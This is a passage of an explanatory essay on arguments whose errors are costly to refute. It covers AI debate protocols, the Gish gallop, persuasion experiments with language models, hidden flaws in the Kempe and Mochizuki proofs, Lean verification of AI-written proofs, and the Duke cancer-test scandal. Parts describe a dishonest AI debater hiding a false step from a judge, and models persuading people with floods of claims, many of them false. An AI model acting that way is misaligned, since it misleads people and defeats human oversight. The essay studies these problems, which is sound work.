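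Enough turns solve the problem in this model, because the supply of distractions is limited. Kovařík and Carey prove that the debate reaches the right answer if each debater has at least as many turns as there are features that matter, since Alice can then reveal all of them herself. If f depends on ten features and Bob has 20 problems with one-part fixes, 50 turns are enough. But for some questions, a debate that is even one turn too short can leave the judge as wrong as possible.

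The judge in the model treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them. A judge who knew that Bob was searching for alarming facts might be less alarmed by them. Kovařík and Carey also suggest checking how much the result depends on who speaks last. If it depends heavily on that, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Another option is a separate debate about whether one side is arguing fairly, but they warn that this may be harder to judge than the original question.

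### Which remedies work against a hidden flaw

In Kovařík and Carey's model, Alice always knows the fix and lacks only the turns to reveal it. Similarly, a scientist facing a gallop can say what is wrong with each claim if she has the time. But an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can't feasibly find the flaw, so some remedies for the gallop don't help against obfuscated arguments.

In a written exchange, the scientist can spend a week on the 90 claims, looking things up and asking colleagues. She can also reuse her answers, because Gish's presentation was formulaic, according to Trott. An answer that takes a day to write is worth the effort if it can be used in 300 debates. Against an obfuscated argument, extra time helps only if the argument is short enough to check in full, like the one about the ball on a string but unlike the one about RSA-2048.

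Scott proposed debating one subject at a time. The creationist speaks for ten minutes on a subject such as intermediate fossils, the scientist replies for five, and the creationist has two minutes to respond. They then swap roles for another subject. By the arithmetic above, this looks no better for the scientist, because the creationist can make 20 claims in his ten minutes and she can refute two in her five. The format could still help her if claims about one subject tend to rest on the same misunderstanding, because a single explanation would then answer many of them.

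Scott reports that the Institute for Creation Research refused to debate whenever anyone offered this format, and she took this as a sign that it would work. The refusals are weak evidence, since people turn down debates for many reasons. A narrow subject wouldn't stop an obfuscated argument anyway, since the physics debates were each about one small question.

Under a stricter rule, a speaker would lose if any one of his claims turned out to be false. The scientist could then win in two minutes by refuting the claim that is easiest to refute, and every additional false claim would give her another target. Doubly-efficient debate uses the same rule.

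The rule is also hard on honest speakers, because they would have to say less. Someone who is right 99% of the time and makes 90 claims has only about a 40% chance of making no mistakes.

This rule doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, because Bob has to name the false claim. Guessing works only when false claims are common. If 60 of the 90 claims in a gallop are false, a scientist who picks one at random wins two times out of three. In the argument about 8051, Bob's chance of guessing right was 1 in 128.

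Interrupting is another remedy for the gallop. Scott refused formal debates but was happy to appear with creationists on radio and television, where she could interrupt Gish and ask whether his claim implied something plainly untrue. This works if the questioner knows which claim to ask about, as the scientist does but Bob doesn't.

### Whether it helps to answer

Scott thought that most scientists who accepted such debates did more harm than good. Psychologists have since used scripted discussions about vaccines and climate change to test whether answering helps. Most of the evidence comes from six online experiments published in 2019 and from *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020). Two of these three researchers also ran the 2019 experiments.

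In six experiments in 2019, 1,773 people heard or read a discussion in which someone rejected the scientific consensus. He attacked vaccination against a made-up disease in five of the experiments and argued against acting on climate change in the other. The discussions worsened people's attitudes to the recommended behaviour by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ from one another), and the effect was largest when nobody replied to him.

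The researchers tested two kinds of reply. One gave the facts, for instance about a vaccine's safety record. The other named the opponent's rhetorical technique, such as demanding that a vaccine be 100% safe when no medical product is. Each improved people's intentions by about a third of a standard deviation, and using both worked no better than using one.

The second kind of reply could help against the gallop. The researchers found that most arguments against vaccination concern one of five topics and use one of five techniques, so a speaker who uses one kind of reply needs to prepare only five answers. If one answer can cover dozens of claims, the scientist no longer needs two minutes for each. The experiments didn't test this, because the opponent made only a point or two, but they are good evidence that a reply helps when there is time for one.

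The 2019 experiments also support Scott in part. In most of them, the discussion left people with worse attitudes and intentions than before, even when a scientist replied. The researchers therefore thought it best for scientists to refuse to take part if that would get the event cancelled. If the event goes ahead without a scientist, refusing is the worst choice.

In 2020, 887 people watched mock television discussions in three laboratory experiments. A reply again reduced the damage, and so did warning viewers beforehand that a balanced panel can make a poorly supported view look stronger than it is. Having five scientists and one opponent on the panel instead of three of each didn't help. The participants were mostly university students, and the researchers don't claim that the warning would work on everyone.

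Some psychologists had worried that repeating a myth to correct it would make people believe it more. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, tried to reproduce this effect and failed.

Little and Sulik (2025), in *How do you argue with a science denial meme?*, studied replies to the short meme "why are there still monkeys?", which misrepresents evolution. Americans who accepted evolution and Americans who denied it both rated literal explanations as clearer and more persuasive than replies that copied the form of the meme. These ratings measure opinions of the replies, not changes in belief, but they suggest that someone correcting an error can't easily save time by being as brief as the person who made it.

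### AI systems that make many claims

Language models can produce claims much faster than people can. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Of the instructions the researchers gave the models, telling them to use facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

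The researchers used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after testing its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but the share was lower in some of the conditions where models made the most claims. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

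It therefore made at least nine false claims in a conversation instead of about two. Refuting them at two minutes each would take about 19 minutes, twice the length of the average conversation.

The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. Another model was no more persuasive when told to make up information than when told to use facts. The number of claims mattered more than whether they were false, as in Scott's later definition of the gallop.

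In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, whom they paid to prepare. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points more. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second.

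The researchers then made an AI write replies of human length at human speed. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the debaters, who had meanwhile practised against the AI. The limit changed reply length, reply speed and the number of claims together, so the comparison can't show which one made the difference. In a separate analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

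People were poor at noticing false claims. The share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought the other side had lied to them (a correlation of 0.05). But when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Nobody in these conversations had the job of answering the persuader. In a debate between two AI systems, the honest one could write as fast as the dishonest one, but a human judge would have to read everything. Even if both sides had a word limit like the one Kenton and colleagues set for Bob, the imbalance would remain, because Alice may need all 150 words to answer an accusation that Bob makes in ten.

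## Long mathematical proofs whose errors were hard to find

A mathematical proof is a conjunctive argument, and the readers who check it have the same job as Bob in a debate. They can take as much time as they want, yet they sometimes miss a wrong step for years. Gish's opponents, by contrast, knew what was wrong with his claims but ran out of time.

### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister and mathematician, published a proof in 1879. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, showed that one step fails.

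Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Shrinking that country to a point leaves a smaller map, which needs only four colours. Kempe then put the country back and had to find a colour for it, which is easy unless its neighbours already use all four.

Suppose there are four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around the middle country. Kempe starts at the red neighbour and finds every country he can reach through only red and green ones. He can swap red and green throughout this chain without giving two bordering countries the same colour. If the chain misses the green neighbour, the swap turns the red neighbour green, and the middle country can be red. If the chain includes the green neighbour, it forms a ring with the middle country that separates the blue neighbour from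 the yellow one. Kempe can then turn the blue neighbour yellow in the same way and colour the middle country blue.

This part is correct. The mistake is in the case of five neighbours, for instance red, blue, red, green and yellow in order. Sometimes a swap that starts at the blue neighbour makes blue available. Otherwise there are two rings through the middle country and the blue neighbour. One is made of blue and green countries and includes the green neighbour, and the other is made of blue and yellow countries and includes the yellow neighbour. Kempe then tries to free red with two swaps:

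1. The blue-green ring separates the red neighbour next to green from the yellow neighbour. He swaps red and yellow in the chain that starts at this red neighbour, which becomes yellow.
2. The blue-yellow ring separates the red neighbour next to yellow from the green neighbour. He swaps red and green in the chain that starts at this red neighbour, which becomes green.

Either swap works by itself. But the two rings can cross at a blue country, and the first swap may then turn a yellow country in the blue-yellow ring red. This opens a gap through which the second chain may reach the green neighbour. The second swap then turns that neighbour red, so red is still unavailable.

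Heawood drew a map of 25 countries on which this happens. Four colours are enough for his map, so it refuted Kempe's method but not the theorem. Heawood also used the sound part of the method to prove that five colours are always enough. Kempe admitted the mistake but could not repair it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

Kempe's conclusion was true, so nobody had a good reason to think it false. When Alice claimed that 8051 was prime, Bob could tell from a quick test that her argument contained an error. No similar test could have warned Kempe's readers, since every map they coloured would have confirmed his result. His paper was only eight pages long, and a patient reader could find the flaw. The 11-year delay is therefore better evidence of how rarely people look for errors in proofs of things they believe than of how hard this error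 was to find.

### Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture is about sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the product is 2 × 11 × 3 × 5 = 330, far more than 15. For 3 + 125 = 128, it is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The conjecture is that sums like the second are rare. More exactly, for any power greater than 1, only finitely many sums have a c larger than the product raised to that power.

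In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, on what he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), and claimed that it proved the abc conjecture. Few people could follow the papers, which also rely on a good deal of his earlier work.

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two specialists in related fields, spent several days discussing the proof with Mochizuki in Kyoto in March 2018. They concluded that there was no proof and located the problem in Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, an inequality from which Mochizuki derives the abc conjecture. His argument compares quantities measured in separate copies of the real numbers. According to Scholze and Stix, if the copies are matched up consistently, the inequality no longer gives any useful information. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified the theory by treating several copies as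 the same when the theory requires them to be distinct.

Two of Mochizuki's colleagues announced in April 2020 that their institute's journal, of which he was chief editor, would publish the papers. They appeared in 2021 and fill more than 700 pages. The blog post *Latest on abc* described it as unheard of for a major journal to publish an important proof that experts publicly call flawed. It quotes Scholze as saying that his judgement had not changed in any way, and the number theorist Kiran Kedlaya as saying that mathematicians' opinions had barely changed since 2018.

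The dispute continues. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, Mochizuki (2025) lists under "mathematical misunderstandings" the question of which copies to identify. Kirti Joshi, who takes a third position, sees a gap in an earlier theorem that Mochizuki builds on and says that his own theory fills it. According to *Eine neue Geometrie*, a 2026 article in the German magazine Spektrum, most specialists regard the abc conjecture as open and IUT as faulty, and hardly any still want to comment.

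Scholze and Stix named the step they thought was wrong, which an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can't do. Their report came six years after the first papers. They could object to the proof without believing that the abc conjecture was false, and most number theorists expect it to be true. Naming the step hasn't ended the dispute, because very few people know enough to judge it. In a recursive debate, Mochizuki would have to split the corollary into smaller claims until an outsider could check one. That is hard when the two sides disagree about which objects the argument is about, as the physics debaters did about "the iceberg".

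### How a proof assistant replaces the opponent

A proof assistant such as Lean can settle such disputes without relying on anyone's authority. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. A debate needs Bob because the judge can read only a little of the argument, but the kernel checks all of it, so nobody has to guess where an error might be.

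A proof assistant also requires Alice to supply every step, whereas in a debate Bob has to find the missing or false one. For Lean to accept his proof, Kempe would have had to prove that his first swap leaves the second chain cut off from the green neighbour. This is false on Heawood's map, so he would have discovered the problem when he tried to prove it. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, another proof assistant.

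Mathematicians have also used proof assistants to check arguments that experts believed but could not certify. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes how referees spent years on Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with large computer calculations, and the referees could not vouch for all of it. Hales decided to have a computer check it, and his team finished in 2014.

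Until recently, formalising a proof this long took years. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reports that AI systems from Anthropic formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in the summer of 2026, writing about 13 million lines of code. By November they could do it in 30 hours. Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, first announced in 2013 and now more than 500 pages long, passed a formal check on 10 November 2026.

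According to the same column, the startup Axiom Math reported finding 96 errors in 47 published papers, which ordinary reading had missed, while formalising the classification of finite simple groups. The proof of that result fills tens of thousands of pages. The company described all the errors as minor and correctable.

Two efforts to formalise IUT are under way. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, presents skeletal Lean code for the disputed step to Corollary 3.12 and discusses using Lean for communication as well as verification. The ZEN Mathematics Center in Japan runs Project LANA, which aims to build a Lean library for IUT's branch of geometry and then verify the theory. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) announced an interim report on 17 July that included a section on remaining issues.

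A complete Lean proof of the abc conjecture would settle whether the conjecture is true, even if nobody agreed about how to understand IUT. The conjecture takes a few lines to state, and any number theorist could check them. Formalising only the disputed step would settle less, because critics could still object that the formal definitions don't match the ones in the papers. If nobody managed to formalise the step, it may still be true.

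### OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased AI model wrote them after the company gave it about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Each result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Quanta Magazine reports that about a third of the results have Lean proofs, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives a figure of about 42% for the main results. OpenAI had promised to add more formal proofs, which may explain the difference.

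OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 more. The changes included repaired proofs and corrected claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae's article, based on *Scientific American*, credits unnamed experts.

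A sign error is easy to recognise once someone points to it, but it is hard to find enough people to read 722 manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Infobae reports that he found seven relevant, and only one of those had a formal proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

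Mathematicians disagree about the quality of the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop", while Hector Pasten of the Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof.

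For the others, a formal proof lets mathematicians accept a result before they understand it. The manuscripts include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems remain hard for computers even when an approximate answer is enough. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that he was fairly sure the proof was right because it had a Lean certificate, although almost no human had yet understood any of the new proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found much of the manuscript unclear.

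According to Infobae, some of the results contradict what experts had believed. Like Bob, an expert in this situation thinks the conclusion is false but can't say which step is wrong. If the result has a Lean proof and the formal statement is the right one, she can be confident that she was mistaken. Without a Lean proof, she has to search for an error in an argument that may be correct. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Peter Scholze will Lösung mathematischer Probleme nicht der KI überlassen* (2026), Scholze said in October that mathematicians had already found errors in AI systems' answers to mathematical problems. There doesn't seem to be a published count of how many of the unformalised results have since been confirmed.

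### What people still have to check

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement means what its author claims. Suppose someone formalises Helfgott's theorem and defines a prime as a number that no whole number strictly between 1 and itself divides. This plausible definition makes 0 and 1 prime. Every prime p then counts as a sum of three primes, because p = 0 + 0 + p. Lean would accept a correct proof of this weaker theorem.

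OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, has raised two doubts of this sort: whether the formal proof is correct, and whether it answers the original question. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the proof passed when mathematicians checked it with verifiers they had built themselves. The magazine adds that they are still discussing the second doubt.

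The other doubt is about the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that its proof doesn't correspond to the Lean proof. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Even so, the computer never checked the argument in the paper.

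In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. OpenAI said a Lean formalisation was complete, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it. The blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* complains that the announcement doesn't explain what "existence" means. A formal proof can't reassure outsiders who haven't seen the statement it proves.

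Some results are much easier to check. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of primes, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day later. Nobody had to read the whole proof, because it builds only on the standard library and people could inspect the short statement.

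The kernel is software too, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a brief news item and the only source for this claim, reports that a bug in the summer of 2026 let Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another well-known open problem. The organisations therefore ran the Riemann proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share the same bug. They also worked from an exported copy of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files could not run.

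A dishonest author who can't get a false step past the kernel could still hide a flaw in the definitions. The Riemann Hypothesis leaves little room for this because its statement is short and uses familiar concepts. A statement about Yang–Mills theory has to define what a quantum field theory is before it can claim that one exists, and a subtle mistake there could make the theorem much weaker than it looks. Checking those definitions takes an expert, though they are far shorter than the proof.

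## Bad science that was expensive to refute

A proof assistant can check every step of a mathematical proof, but it can't detect mixed-up samples in a medical study. Outsiders can repeat the study's analysis only if the researchers disclose what they measured and how they processed the data. Without that information, finding a simple mistake can take months, and persuading others that it matters can take years, as they did with a set of cancer tests from Duke University.

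### What the Duke researchers claimed

In late 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke reported in the journal Nature Medicine that they could predict which chemotherapy drugs would work for a particular patient. They started from the NCI60, a standard panel of 60 cancer cell lines on which the US government tests drugs. For each drug, they followed three steps:

1. They chose the cell lines that were most sensitive and most resistant to the drug.
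2. They looked for the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, using microarrays, which measure thousands of genes at once.
3. They built a model from these genes that classified a patient's tumour as sensitive or resistant.

They reported success with seven common drugs. In a later paper, Potti, Nevins and European colleagues suggested that the method could have raised the response rate in one group of breast cancer patients from 44% to 70%.

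Researchers at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method and asked two of the center's statisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to help. In *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, Baggerly and Coombes (2009) call their work forensic bioinformatics, which means using raw data and published results to work out what the original researchers must have done.

### Rebuilding the analysis

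The Duke team's software and the NCI60 measurements were public, but the team had not clearly recorded which cell lines and patient samples it used, or which it labelled as sensitive.

This caused a lot of work in checking the test for the drug cisplatin. The Duke paper listed 45 genes and included a heat map, a grid of colours showing how active each gene was in nine resistant and six sensitive cell lines. The lines came from a set of 30, and Baggerly and Coombes had to work out which 15 they were.

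They first plotted the listed genes for all 30 lines and saw no difference between sensitive and resistant ones. Some of the team's earlier gene lists had been off by one row, so they replaced each gene with the next one in the table, and two clear groups appeared. These groups gave them a first guess at the cell lines, and the Duke software produced 30 of the listed genes from it. They then changed the status of one line at a time, keeping the change that improved the match most. Two changes raised the number of matching genes to 36 and then 41, and the software reproduced the published heat map exactly.

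The software never produced the other four genes on the list. The Duke team had singled them out as biological support for the result because some of them help cells repair DNA. Two of the four weren't on the microarray that supplied the data.

Baggerly and Coombes found similar problems with other drugs.

| Drug | What the Duke team reported | What Baggerly and Coombes found |
|---|---|---|
| Doxorubicin | A successful test on 122 patient samples, 23 sensitive and 99 resistant | The original study had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant patients. Only 84 samples were distinct, and some had both labels |
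| Pemetrexed | A list of 85 genes | Every gene was off by one row, and the sensitive and resistant labels were the wrong way round |
| Cyclophosphamide | A score of 0.943, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing | Their closest reconstruction scored 0.348 |
| Temozolomide | A heat map for this drug | The heat map was the one for cisplatin |

Reversed labels are dangerous because a test that otherwise worked would recommend the drug to the patients it wouldn't help. The cyclophosphamide result was implausible from the start, because the drug works only after the body converts it into its active form and so does nothing to cells in a dish. When Baggerly and Coombes applied the method without these errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

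Neither their paper nor the official review, the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), gives the total hours they spent. But the review estimates that outside statisticians would probably have needed four to six weeks of intensive work to examine the tests properly, and says that Lisa McShane, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute (NCI), spent many months on the case.

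### Four years from the first question to the first retraction

The first error didn't take long to find. In *Forensic Bioinformatics*, Baggerly (2011) says he first emailed Nevins on 8 November 2006 and reported the shifted gene lists on 4 December. The Duke researchers acknowledged the shift in January 2007 but treated such errors as clerical and insisted that the tests worked.

They also kept changing the data. Their second correction, in August 2008, replaced the doxorubicin file with a new list of 95 samples. Fifteen entries were duplicates, and six samples appeared as both sensitive and resistant.

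Journals gave the critics little help. Nature Medicine published their letter in November 2007 with a reply in which Potti and Nevins said they had made the method work again. The Journal of Clinical Oncology published a letter about one paper but twice rejected a letter about another without explanation. Lancet Oncology rejected a third letter in June 2008, and Baggerly quotes a comment that the dispute was "a statistical debate with no right or wrong answer". Nature Medicine then rejected a second letter and referred the critics back to Potti and Nevins. In September 2009, the Annals of Applied Statistics accepted the full critique within two weeks.

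By then, three clinical trials at Duke were using the tests to choose patients' drugs. According to the Institute of Medicine, one enrolled 56 patients with breast cancer and the other two enrolled 47 and 24 patients with lung cancer, a total of 127. *Learning from the Duke Case and the IOM Translational Omics Report* (Baggerly, 2012) gives a total of 117. A fourth trial, at a cancer centre in Florida, had enrolled four patients.

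Duke suspended its trials in October 2009 and asked two outside statisticians to review the science. During the review, the Duke team posted data on the 59 ovarian tumour samples it had used to test the cisplatin predictions. Baggerly found that 43 samples had the wrong labels and the other 16 had the wrong gene names. He sent his findings to Duke, but at Nevins's request the university's leaders kept them from the reviewers for fear of biasing the review. The reviewers called the tests scientifically valid, although they wrote that they couldn't find a description of the methods detailed enough to replicate the results. Duke restarted the trials in early 2010.

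NCI had more power than the critics. It found out that it was partly funding one of the trials, so it could demand data and code. It couldn't reproduce the cisplatin results, and in June 2010 it told Duke to find the original measurements. William Barry, a Duke statistician, found that some of them differed from the figures the team had given NCI. The test's predictions matched the team's figures, but the association disappeared completely with the original ones.

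Duke suspended the trials again in July 2010, before Barry had finished. A week earlier, the newsletter The Cancer Letter had reported that Potti claimed prizes he never won, including a Rhodes Scholarship. These claims were much easier for outsiders to check than a gene list. The first retraction came in November 2010, four years after Baggerly's first email, and Nature Medicine retracted the original paper two months later. Baggerly counted ten retracted papers by July 2012. Baggerly (2025), in *The Importance of Reproducibility in High-Throughput Biology*, adds that the federal Office of Research Integrity officially found fraud in November 2015 and that patients' lawsuits led to at least 11 settlements.

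### A trial that fell apart when someone opened the file

Raw data can settle a dispute much more directly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several trials seemed to show that ivermectin, a drug against parasites, helped patients. One of the most favourable was by Ahmed Elgazzar. Jack Lawrence, a master's student in London, had to analyse the paper on it for his thesis. According to the magazine Cosmos, the patient data were on a password-protected server, and Lawrence got in by guessing the password, 1234. He soon noticed that some patients had died before the study began.

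Lawrence contacted other researchers who look for errors in published data. Two of them, Nick Brown and James Heathers, found that the averages and recovery times were close to impossible. Astral Codex Ten's *Ivermectin*, a blog post, adds that the same four patients seemed to appear repeatedly, as if someone had copied and pasted them.

The trial had influenced several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. When researchers excluded the trial, much of ivermectin's apparent benefit disappeared. The meta-analyses had been based on published summaries, which don't give each patient's date of death. The data file showed that the trial was worthless, but not whether ivermectin works.

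### How long corrections usually take

The Duke case was unusually complicated, but a delay of several years is common. In *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, Shivantha, Au and colleagues (2025) measured how long journals take to act on reported problems. Between 2017 and 2024, they wrote to editors and publishers about 891 papers whose data they considered untrustworthy, explaining their concerns about each.

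By April 2024, the journals had decided only 263 of the 891 cases. They had retracted 152 papers, published warnings about 75, corrected six and cleared 30. They decided 13% of the 891 cases within a year. Shivantha and colleagues estimate a median time to decision of 38 months, using a method that allows for the undecided cases. A committee of the British parliament had recommended a limit of two months.

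The researchers chose the papers themselves, and nearly nine in ten came from the Middle East, so the figures don't show how common bad data are. Journals may also have dealt with the clearest cases first, and would then confirm a smaller share of the rest. But the figures are good evidence about delay. One journal settled 19 of its 24 cases and retracted 18 papers, while another settled none of its 11. This suggests that delay depends heavily on the editors, not only on how hard the errors are to verify.

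Other studies measure the time from publication to retraction:

- *Retractions in Rheumatology* gives a median of 18 months, with no significant improvement since 2000.
- *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* gives a median of 805.5 days, or about 26 months.
- *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* gives an average of 1.66 years, or about 20 months.

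These delays look shorter than the 38 months, even though they start earlier, because they leave out bad papers that journals haven't retracted, which may be the majority. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a 2023 study of more than 17,000 papers that readers had criticised on the website PubPeer. Only 21.5% of them had received corrections.

If people who cheat hide their errors well, retractions for misconduct should take longer than retractions for honest mistakes. In rheumatology they did, with a median of 18 months for misconduct and 13 for data errors. In nursing, retractions for honest mistakes took longer, about 28 months compared with 17 for misconduct, but that comparison is unreliable because journals retracted a large batch of recent papers for misconduct in 2023.

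### How far the cases resemble obfuscated arguments

Baggerly and Coombes were at first in much the same position as an honest Bob. By March 2007, they had found that randomly chosen cell lines predicted as well as the ones Duke had reported. This was a strong reason to doubt the method, but it didn't explain why the published tests had succeeded. They could point to shifted gene lists, but the Duke researchers could reply that these errors didn't affect the tests. The mislabelled data behind the cisplatin result did not become public until November 2009.

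Like the judge in Barnes and Christiano's example, the judges saw two experts who each said the other was wrong. Duke's leaders told the Institute of Medicine that they had at first thought the dispute was about arcane methods. That was a reasonable guess from the outside, since statisticians often disagree about methods.

The Duke case differs from an obfuscated argument in who could find the flaw. When Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime, she doesn't know its factors and has no record of them, so Bob would gain nothing by reading everything she has. At Duke, the errors could be found in the university's own records. Nevins described another example to the Institute of Medicine, a set of 133 breast cancer patients. The team's version and the original both had 34 patients who responded to treatment and 99 who didn't, but 24 patients had the wrong label, 12 in each direction. The totals didn't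 reveal the errors, but anyone with both lists could find them by comparing line by line.

Some people inside Duke also had doubts. The Cancer Letter's *Duke Scandal Timeline* records that Bradford Perez, a medical student in Potti's laboratory, resigned, took his name off publications and wrote a memo about his concerns. Duke officials persuaded him not to send a detailed report to the foundation funding his research. In October 2008, a year before they suspended the trials, Duke administrators met to discuss Potti, apparently because of the memo.

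Most of the time was also spent after the flaw had been found. In debate theory, the hard part is finding the false step, and the judge can check it as soon as Bob names it. Baggerly and Coombes found their first error in less than a month, then spent years trying to get editors and officials to act. Shivantha and colleagues also waited for decisions on problems they had already described. A debate protocol that found the flaw faster would not have saved much of this time unless the judge was also required to examine it.

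### Making the claimant show the data

Baggerly and Coombes think journals will eventually have to require complete scripts as well as raw data. A script lists every step of an analysis so that a computer can repeat it. Requiring one moves the work to the person making the claim, as doubly-efficient debate does by making Alice write out her whole argument. Under such a rule, the Duke researchers would have had to commit to one version of the data and the method, which they never did. When NCI ran the code for another of the Duke tests twice on the same data, it got different results.

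The timing of disclosure matters as well as the amount. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the Duke researchers in 2009 that they should have applied for permission to use the tests in trials. The Institute of Medicine thinks that FDA reviewers would probably have asked for the validation data and fixed procedures, and would have exposed some of the problems before any patient was involved.

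Requiring authors to deposit their raw data achieves little if nobody enforces the rule. Baggerly and Coombes cite a survey of 18 papers in Nature Genetics, which had such a rule. For ten of the papers, the published information was not enough to reproduce the results even in principle, and Baggerly says the surveyors reproduced only two. He suggests that journals choose perhaps one paper every three months, repeat its analysis and publish the outcome. This would take far less work than checking every paper, and every author would have to be prepared for a check.

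Lawrence and four colleagues proposed a stricter rule in a letter to Nature Medicine in September 2021. According to Medical Xpress (2021), the rule is that meta-analysts should exclude every trial whose individual patient data hasn't been shared. This is a blunter version of what Bob does in prover-estimator debate, where he lowers his probability for a claim without knowing where it fails. Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, who co-wrote the letter, told ScienceAlert that meta-analysis currently relies almost entirely on trust.

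Shivantha and colleagues cite a study that checked the trustworthiness of 374 trials in 18 reviews of pregnancy and childbirth research. The check excluded 95 trials, about a quarter, and led to important changes in the conclusions or implications of six reviews.

But strict rules also exclude honest work. Suppose 25 of 100 trials are fabricated and 75 are honest, and 45 of the honest teams can still produce their patients' records. If none of the fabricators can produce convincing data, a rule that counts only verifiable trials removes all 25 fabricated ones, but it removes 30 honest ones too. The loss would fall mostly on older trials and on teams that never planned to share data. Lawrence and his colleagues answer that researchers can protect patients' privacy by planning early and removing identifying details. That helps future trials, but not those whose patients never agreed to share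 their records.

Documenting an analysis properly also takes time. Baggerly and Coombes adopted reports that contain the code for every result, and found that the extra initial work often saved time when they had to change an analysis months or years later. A team that never returns to its analysis benefits less, although its critics still save time.

Disclosure also works best against careless cheats. The errors in the Elgazzar file were obvious as soon as someone looked, but a more careful cheat could invent patients with plausible dates and realistic variation. Checking the file alone might then reveal nothing wrong, and someone would have to compare it with hospital records or repeat the trial.
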